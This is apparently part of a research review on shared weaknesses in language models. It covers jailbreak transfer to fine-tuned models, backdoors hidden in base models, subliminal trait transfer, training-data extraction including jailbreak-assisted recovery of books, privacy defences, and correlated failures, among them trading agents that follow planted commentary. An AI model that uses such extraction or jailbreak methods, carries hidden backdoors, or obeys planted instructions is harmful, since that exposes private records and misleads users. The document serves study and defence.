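Their results for attacks prepared directly on each model are more informative. On one set of harmful requests, the same standard attack succeeded an average of 54.5% of the time against the eight bases and 55.0% against their fine-tuned versions. The difference was at most 2 percentage points for any base. The paper calls the second figure a transfer rate, so that figure may leave out prompts that broke only the fine-tuned model, in which case the true rate would be higher. The researchers also fine-tuned for only one pass through each data set, and longer or less careful fine-tuning could do more damage.

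To separate inherited failures from new ones, researchers would need a fixed set of prompts prepared on neither model. Suppose they try 1,000 such prompts on a base and on a fine-tuned version of it, with these results:

| | Breaks the fine-tuned model | Does not break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaks the base** | 240 | 60 |
| **Does not break the base** | 70 | 630 |

The 70 prompts that break only the fine-tuned model are new failures, and fine-tuning fixed 60 of the base model's failures. The TSR is 24% and would be the same even if there were no new failures. It can therefore show that weaknesses carry over, but not what share of a fine-tuned model's failures came from the base model.

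Some of the 240 shared failures may not be inherited either, since a prompt that breaks almost any model would also break both of these. To check, the researchers would also need to fine-tune an unrelated base model on the same data. Prompts that break the first base model and its fine-tuned version, but neither version of the unrelated model, are the best candidates for inherited weaknesses. If the same new failures appear in both fine-tuned models, the fine-tuning data is the likely cause.

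Each model should also answer each prompt several times. If a prompt succeeds 10% of the time on both models and each model answers only once, there is a 9% chance that it fails on the base model and succeeds on the fine-tuned one. Researchers would then count it as a new weakness even though both models are equally vulnerable to it.

### A secret change before fine-tuning

Most existing defences did little against Tan and colleagues' attack. For models derived from Llama2-7b, adding refusal examples to the fine-tuning data reduced the TSR only from 69.6% to 66.6%. The best existing method, which alters the model's internal representations, reduced it to 54.6%.

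The paper's own defence, PGP-Guard, reduced the TSR to 18.2%. Before fine-tuning, the company changes the base model's weights in a secret way that leaves its answers the same. It reorders some of the model's internal units, and multiplies some weights while dividing others so the effects cancel out. It then fine-tunes this altered copy as usual. Across the eight bases, the defence reduced the TSR to between 16.4% and 33.8%.

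Ordinary performance changed little. For models derived from Llama2-7b, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 28.3% to 29.3%, which is within normal variation. The share of valid programs fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one set of coding tasks and from 100% to 96.1% on another.

As with automated diversity, rearranging the weights does not stop a jailbreak by itself, so any protection has to come from the fine-tuning that follows. Reordering the units should make no difference even after fine-tuning, since standard fine-tuning would produce the same model with its units in a different order. Multiplying and dividing the weights is more likely to explain any protection, because it changes how much each training step affects the model's behaviour. Researchers could check by testing the two changes separately.

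An attacker could guess a secret change, apply it to the public base model and fine-tune the result. Tan and colleagues tried this ten times for each of three base models, and each attempt took about 12 hours of GPU time. Guessing did not help much, as the best attempts had an average TSR of 29.9%, compared with about 25% for attackers who made no guess.

The low TSR means only that the public base is a worse guide to the protected models' weaknesses, not that those models have fewer of them. An attacker who can send the fine-tuned model many requests could still search for jailbreaks directly. The method also requires the company to keep its weights secret, so it does not work for anyone who wants to publish a fine-tuned model.

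### Backdoors in a base model

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model, unlike the unintended weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and it appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure programs except when a request mentions a particular project. If the base model has a backdoor, every company that fine-tunes it starts with a copy. The backdoor works as a one-way channel from the base model to those companies, like the one from any software supplier to its users.

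Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. If no example in the fine-tuning data contains the trigger, training does not directly discourage the hidden behaviour. The behaviour might still fade as a side effect, especially if the company trains for a long time or on tasks close to the hidden one, but the company could not easily tell whether this had happened.

Ordinary testing is also unlikely to find a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. At a million prompts a day, trying them all would take more than 300,000 years. Testers may have a better chance if similar phrases also activate the backdoor, or if they can find signs of it in the model's internal states. For a company without the expertise to look for such signs, it matters a good deal who trained the base model and whether the download is the file the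 developer released.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with a common base can also affect each other after developers fine-tune them separately. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called one such effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes an experiment that follows their procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, ask it to continue sequences of numbers, and filter out any answer that refers to cats. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

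The student model sometimes picks up the teacher model's preference for cats, even though the training data consists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small Qwen model, and that other researchers later found it in a Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues did not observe it when the teacher and student had different base models.

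A likely explanation is that the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it generates. A student with the same original weights can imitate those choices most easily by moving towards the internal state that produced them. The same numbers would not pass the preference to a model with different weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* similarly explains the effect as the student learning a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal states that pushes its answers towards a trait.

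Ancestry therefore seems to matter more here than in Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment. The student models in that experiment learned from ordinary plain-language answers, which a model from any family can imitate, and they became more similar to teachers from other families.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect comes from LoRA and is not a general property of fine-tuning. If so, companies that fine-tune all the weights have less to worry about, but many use LoRA because it is cheap. This explanation is also hard to check for the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

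A model might pick up harmful tendencies, such as flattering users or giving careless medical advice, in the same way as a preference for cats. Companies often fine-tune on text written by another model, and reading or filtering that text would not reveal such a trait. They can reduce the risk by recording which model produced the data and, where possible, choosing one with a different base from the model they are training.

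## Whether a shared model leaks its contributors' data

Training text can shape a model's traits, and the model may also repeat it. Users can't change a finished model's weights, but everyone whose text the developer trained on has already changed them slightly, and every reply depends on them. The weights are in effect a shared variable that contributors write to, often unknowingly, and users read from.

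### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. *Extraction* means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, stresses the difference between memorisation, which is a property of the model, and extraction, which concerns its outputs. Attackers can extract only memorised passages, and they may fail to extract some of those. *Membership inference* means trying to determine only whether the training data included a particular text, usually by checking whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text that was not in the training data.

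Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of patients with HIV. An attacker who knows most of one patient's record can use membership inference to learn the diagnosis, even if the model never repeats a word of the record. If the records include home addresses, extraction could reveal a patient's address to someone who knew much less about them.

A test of whether a record was in the training data is a poor substitute for a test of whether the model will reveal it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of small models. They rated a recent membership test on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means always right. The test scored above 0.96 on several models at recognising training text, but only 0.54 overall at predicting which planted values a model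 would reveal. An auditor who ran only the membership test would know that the records had affected the model, but not which phone numbers it was likely to reveal.

### Extracting published text

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that attackers of that period could recover hundreds of training passages word for word, including rare and sensitive ones. Carlini's group later found that memorisation increases with model size, prompt length and the number of times a text appears in the training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, including one string of just over 4,000 characters.

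The standard test takes a passage of 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50, or about 38 words. Shorter matches may be common phrases that any good model would produce. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the probability of an exact match instead of checking one reply. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 tokens, each given all the text before it:

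p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Even if the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the probability p of producing a whole 50-token passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if p was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. As a check, they tested four books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached that threshold, and in one book none reached even a trillionth of it.

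They tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The next table shows the share of each of two books that lies in passages with a probability of at least 1%. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data.

| Model | First *Harry Potter* book | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
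| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the whole collection of books. That average is a poor guide to the risk to any one author, because the model had memorised nearly all of some books and almost nothing of most others.

Hosted models have refusals and filters that downloaded weights lack. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four hosted models in August and September 2025. They supplied a short opening from each of 13 books and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

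| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost, excluding any jailbreak | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so it may have memorised more than that chapter. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The providers have since released newer models.

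A customer who can fine-tune a hosted model may be able to undo the training that makes it withhold memorised text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors. The paper claims that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

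Cooper considers that figure invalid. It counts matches as short as five words, combines 100 attempts at each excerpt, and relies on summaries that may reveal some of the original wording. In Liu and colleagues' own breakdown, 77% of the words they counted in books by other authors came from matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% from matches of more than 50. But with GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 69% of the novel *Coraline*, which is hard to explain by chance. Cooper also accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text. The effect is therefore probably real, although the headline figure exaggerates it.

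### Private records

Results for famous books may not carry over to private records. Copies and quotations of a famous book are all over the internet, while a company may have a customer's phone number in only a few places. Anyone can also check an extracted chapter against the book, but they can't tell from a phone number itself whether the model invented it.

Noor and colleagues tested how repetition affects leakage. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, in the data used to fine-tune four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. Their attacker knew the text just before each planted value. Gemma-2-2B leaked 47% of the values that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rates were 16% and 64%. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost none of the values that appeared ten times but 62% of those that appeared 50 times.

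To rule out that some values were easier to memorise, the researchers also trained Gemma-2-2B on the same 50 values at different frequencies. The model revealed none of the values when each appeared once, 36% when each appeared five times and 90% when each appeared ten times. A value that appears once therefore seems fairly safe from this attack, at least in small models. But company records often repeat personal details, for example when a patient makes several visits or a customer signs every email with a phone number.

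Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, looked at other causes of memorisation, using student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications. They split each collection in half and trained one model on each half. For every token in a record, they compared the two models' probabilities:

advantage = log p(model that saw the record) − log p(model that did not).

Both models learn what an address looks like, so comparing their probabilities largely cancels out that knowledge. If the first model gives a particular house number a 20% chance and the second gives it 0.1%, the 200-fold difference is evidence that the first has memorised it.

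Memorisation was stronger with small data sets, high learning rates and details that the model could not work out from the rest of the record. It also kept growing after the model had stopped improving on new text, up to about ten times as many passes through the data. Stopping training earlier prevented much of this. But developers choose when to stop by looking at average performance, so stopping early helps least with the rare, unpredictable details that often make up sensitive information.

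Averages can also hide high risks for individuals. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical imaging models in which membership inference barely beat guessing overall but was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

There is less evidence about users' chats. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data that included planted conversations. The models memorised the conversations but could not assign a meaningful probability to the description of the person behind them. This is somewhat reassuring for users who fear that a model will deduce things about them, but not for users who typed a secret into a chat. Someone who mentions the same address in 20 chats may also face a higher risk, but the tests with planted phone numbers did not cover repetition where the surrounding text differs each time.

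Some organisations use federated learning to avoid pooling their records. Each member trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights, which a central server combines into one model. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* (2025) found that simple methods could still extract training data from the combined model, and that larger models leaked more. An attack that followed the model's updates during training extracted even more. A hospital in a federation may therefore be at greater risk from another member, which sees those updates, than from a user who sees only the finished model.

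### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy puts a limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record, and let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard condition, which must hold for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes:

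Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If ε is 2, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, leaving δ aside. If a model trained without Alice's record would have a one-in-a-million chance of printing her phone number in reply to some prompt, a model trained with it would have at most a 7.4-in-a-million chance. The limit applies to both membership inference and extraction, whatever prompts the attacker uses, even if the attacker has the weights.

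The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, scales down any change above a set size (clipping), and adds random noise to the total. Clipping limits any one example's influence, and the noise hides what remains.

Noor and colleagues first tested clipping without noise. On Llama-3.2-1B, it cut extraction of values that appeared 20 times from 95% to 39%, but they extracted every value that appeared 50 times. On Gemma-3-1B, clipping increased extraction of values that appeared 50 times from 62% to 83%. When they combined clipping with noise, at an ε of 5, they extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models.

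The models also became less accurate. The following table shows their accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would get about 33%. Google had already pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | DP-SGD with ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.6% | 58.0% |
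| VaultGemma-1B | 54.1% | 32.4% |

An ε of 5 is also a weak formal guarantee, because it allows a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The good results against extraction are experimental, so a better attack might extract more. Marek and colleagues used a strong membership test on a different model, Pythia 1B, with an ε of 8, which allows a factor of nearly 3,000. The test's average score fell from nearly 1 without differential privacy to 0.78 when the fine-tuning data resembled the pretraining data and 0.73 when it did not. Both scores are still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, whereas Noor and colleagues' membership test scored close to 0.5 at the same ε.

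With an ε of 0.1, the scores were 0.64 and 0.61. If δ is negligible, the definition of differential privacy limits the average score to about 0.53 at that setting, so some of the apparent leakage probably came from how the researchers ran the test. For example, the texts inside and outside the training data may have differed in some other way.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee becomes weaker if a record appears more than once. Start with training data that does not contain Alice's record and add k copies one at a time. Each addition can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, so all k together can multiply it by up to

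e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε).

In other words, k copies turn ε into kε. The allowance δ grows too, by even more than k times.

*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a privacy guarantee with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Google's 1-billion-parameter model. The guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a whole document or person. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

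| Copies of a sequence | Effective ε | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times |

With seven copies, Alice's one-in-a-million chance could in theory become a certainty. The guarantee is also weaker for a long document spread over several sequences and for a person who appears on many web pages. To some extent this is unavoidable, because a model learns facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from the many documents that repeat them.

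These are worst-case limits, and the actual leakage may be far lower. Google tested about a million training passages with the standard 50-token method and found no memorisation in VaultGemma, even counting continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. The same test found some memorisation in every other Gemma model.

Private training made VaultGemma considerably less capable. The first three rows of this table come from Google's report and the last from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). All values are percentages.

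| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy when writing about science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google says VaultGemma is roughly as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of its gap with Gemma 3 may come from its use of Gemma 2's older training data and methods. The large drop in general knowledge is expected, because a model trained this way has trouble learning any fact that only a few documents mention, whether it is a private phone number or the date of a minor battle.

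Google has also used differential privacy to fine-tune larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the company's software for private training, mentions models with several billion parameters, but its example of private pretraining is VaultGemma.

Private pretraining also does not protect records that a company adds later. After ordinary fine-tuning, VaultGemma revealed 46% of the values that Noor and colleagues had planted 50 times. Private fine-tuning likewise does not remove anything the base model has already memorised.

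### Cheaper protections

Removing duplicates from the training data is the easiest protection and usually does not make the model less capable. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing duplicates substantially reduced extraction. The experiments with planted values suggest why, since the same model revealed 90% of the values planted ten times and none of those planted once. But software that looks for identical documents will miss a phone number that appears in ten different emails. Developers also usually train on fine-tuning data several times, which repeats even a unique record.

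Output filters block replies that match protected text. They can stop a chatbot from reciting a novel, but earlier work cited in the same paper found that information may remain recoverable even when a system prevents exact copies. A paraphrase of a medical record discloses as much as the original. The filter also needs a list of what to protect, which for private records would be another sensitive shared store. If the filter blocks only text on that list, a user could ask the model to repeat a guess and learn from a refusal that the guess was right. A filter on a provider's server also does nothing once attackers can download the weights.

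Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' method, TRAP, works during training and does not need a list. It penalises the model whenever its advantage over the comparison model on a token exceeds a set threshold. On the essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorisation almost to the level of a model that had never seen the records, with little loss of ability. In the same tests, differential privacy removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Unlike differential privacy, however, TRAP does not guarantee protection against untried attacks. The developer must also keep the comparison model secret, because it is trained on its own half of the records without protection.

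A provider with many business customers can keep their records apart by training a separate LoRA adapter (a small addition to a fixed base model) for each customer and using it only for that customer's requests. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, an adapter for a model with 1 billion parameters had about 1 million parameters, so a provider could store about a thousand adapters in the space of one more copy of the model. If the server always loads the right adapter, one customer's fine-tuning records can't affect another customer's replies.

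The adapter doesn't protect those records from people who use the customer's own application. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned all their models with LoRA, and the models still revealed up to 95% of the values planted 20 times. A hospital that offers its fine-tuned assistant to the public would still need to remove repeated details or train with differential privacy. Separate adapters also don't protect authors whose books are in the base model.

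Customers with separate adapters don't learn from each other's records either. To get that benefit, they need the provider to train one model on everyone's data. A privacy guarantee for each record would then do little to protect a company that contributes thousands of them. With 1,000 records and an ε of 2 for each, simply multiplying the two gives the company an effective ε of 2,000, which is no guarantee. The provider could instead limit each company's total influence and add enough noise to hide it, but with only a few dozen companies, that noise would probably obscure most of what they hoped to learn from each other.

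## Whether using different models prevents common failure

Customers with separate adapters still depend on one base model and the provider that runs it. Using different models can keep them from failing together only if enough customers are willing to do so and the models fail on different inputs.

### Why everyone may choose the same model

Geer's group warned in 2003 about what an attacker could do to a monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a monoculture can do harm even without an attack or any other unusual event. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for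 both firms.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 points to whichever firm hires them. Recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60% of the time. (These figures assume the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number, 2 for the recruiters and 2.17 for the algorithm.) The table shows how many points a firm gets on average.

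| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 123.6 points instead of the 124.1 it would have had if neither had adopted it. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her. This happens 12.7% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the firms use two independent rankings.

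Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this trap exists for any level of recruiter accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other ranking models do not. In one of them, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in another, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

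The loss is about 0.5% in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's, and it disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to overall welfare there. The incentives matter more than the size of the loss, because each company has a reason to choose the most accurate model available even if all of them would do better with more variety.

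### What averaging cannot remove

A company could create some variety for itself by asking several models and averaging their answers, much like the ensemble that Hedden and Raghavan proposed for hiring. How much this helps depends on the correlation between the models' errors, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose there are N models, each error has variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N²:

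[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero. It does nothing to the second, so the variance can never fall below ρσ².

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) estimated these quantities for language models that trade a financial asset. The variance for a single model was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula gives the following values.

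| Number of models | Variance of the average | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 4 | 0.0128 | 0.0053 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Using eight of these models is not quite as good as using two independent ones. Most of the benefit comes from adding the second and third models, and a company that pays for twenty gets little more.

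Copies of a single model make even more correlated errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. By the same formula, ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that a single agent achieved.

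Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 invented scenarios and averaged five answers to each. For every model, they estimated how much of its trading responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then analysed the remainder. This remainder is slightly different from error because the scenarios also varied recent price movements and analysts' opinions. Two models that react sensibly to the same analyst would look correlated even if neither made a mistake. The floor of 0.010 is a limit on how far shared behaviour averages out, and only some of that behaviour may be harmful.

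### Whether another company's model makes other mistakes

Across the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, Ross and colleagues found higher correlations in pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability, whichever of two tests they used. Coming from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 with one test and 0.28 with the other). They concluded that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure.

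Twenty-one pairs of models are too few to show that the provider has no effect. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model affects six data points, and a regression that treats the pairs as independent will underestimate the uncertainty. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company. With so few, the study could have missed a real effect.

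Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Increase if from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% | 6.6 points |
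| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33.3% | 2.2 points |

Sharing a company had a significant effect on both leaderboards, but not in a smaller test with 20 models that rated job applicants. The effect on the leaderboards was modest, and Ross and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size. Kim and colleagues agree with them that more accurate models have more similar errors, even when they come from different companies. Accuracy mattered more than a shared company on Helm, but less than a shared company or architecture on HuggingFace.

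Models from different companies can also fail in the same way. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both would have gained almost no diversity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a system is, and recommends measuring how the models behave.

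### How much of the agreement is a shared flaw

Models can agree more often than chance would predict without sharing a defect. One wrong answer may be much more plausible than the others, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 models were marked wrong. On some of these, every model gave the same answer, which could be due to a shared defect or an error in the answer key.

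Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on how one expects independent models to behave and on which models and questions one includes. If the baseline for independence allows for some questions being harder than others, part of the apparent monoculture may disappear. This is a good reason to distrust a single headline correlation, but a user still gets a wrong answer from both models, whatever the reason.

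*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This measure exaggerates the similarity because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any misconception. The finding is still consistent with the others, but the 0.77 isn't comparable with Ross and colleagues' 0.48.

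Correlated errors matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a model gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and a checking model gets 12 of those 20 wrong. At the average rate on Helm, the two will give the same wrong answer about seven times, and the checker will approve all seven. If both had 20% error rates and were independent, this would happen about once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of correlated weakness, under the name "monoculture collapse", as one of six ways that a company's cooperating agents can fail. A second model is still worth using as a checker, because it catches the other 13 errors in this example.

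Using a more varied set of models may also reduce accuracy. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank real résumés. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms got the worst hires when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory would suggest. But they got the best hires when each used a recent model from one of five companies, rather than a random model from a more varied set. The recent models made more similar errors but were accurate enough to make up for it.

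### Where useful differences come from

Different models may fail together because they learned from the same data. Suppose one job applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose qualifications look unusual. A sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that only more data can reliably reduce some such failures, however many models a developer trains. Other failures come from random choices during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can reduce those, at least for some learning methods.

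Changing the task may reduce common failures even with the same model. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a test in which models wrote formal specifications of what a program should do, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different languages. When both specifications were wrong, they had the same error in 25.2% of cases with one language and 21.9% with two, a reduction of about an eighth. On a second set of problems, the rate fell by just under half, from 10.1% to 5.7%. These reductions are useful, but a reviewer could still miss the many identical errors that remain.

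### When everyone reads the same false report

Different models may also fail together because they receive the same bad information. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. With accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the share of language models increased, because the models behaved similarly and all pushed the price in the right direction.

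The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 to 68% of their orders moved the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow planted instructions.

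Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment did not test whether mixing families would have helped. Ross and colleagues address that question with theory, dividing the leftover behaviour into a part shared within a model family, a part shared by all agents because of common circumstances, and a part specific to each agent. Suppose these parts make up 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. Averaging many agents from one family removes only the last part and leaves 50% of the original variance. Splitting the agents equally between two families leaves 35%, and using ten families leaves 23%. No mixture gets below 20%, because every agent reads the same reports.

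A company that wants two models to check each other should consider giving them different sources too, because two models that summarise the same forged invoice will probably report the same amount.

### How many attacks it takes

Variance is a poor guide to how easily someone could break into many systems, because an attacker does not average the models' answers. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting attacks instead. Its measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group.

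Suppose one jailbreak breaks six of eight models, and the other two each need their own. Breaking three quarters of the group takes one attack, so the SAR is 1/8, or 0.125. Breaking all eight takes three attacks, so the SAR is 3/8, or 0.375. A low SAR means that a few attacks can break most of the group.

The researchers tested what happens when several models learn from the same teacher. They trained one group of six models and another of eight on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, then on text from Claude Opus. Before and after each stage, they searched for strings of text that would make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. The table gives the average number of attacks the search needed.

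| Models to break | Before | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the six | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the six | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| All of the eight | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Half of the eight | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The eight models came from five companies, so an attacker who knew only their names would have expected them to be quite different. After both rounds of training, breaking all of them took 29% fewer attacks. Like the distillation experiment on jailbreak transfer, this result shows that models can come to share weaknesses without sharing a base model.

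Some of the decline probably comes from each model becoming easier to break. In a separate group of ten small models, SAR fell by 15% while the models' average individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared each group of language models with an earlier version of the same group, but not with a group in which every model learned from a different teacher, so we can't tell how much of the effect comes from sharing a teacher and how much from this kind of training in general. The six models also had no safety training at the start, so they are a poor guide to how a typical commercial model would change.

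The estimates also depend on the attack, which searches for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the process on the rest. A jailbreak that works on all eight models may exist even if the search doesn't find one. When the search cannot break enough models, the group gets the maximum SAR of 1, so a weak search makes a group look robust. The error from choosing attacks one at a time has a proven limit, but that limit depends on how close each search comes to the best possible attack, which nobody can observe.

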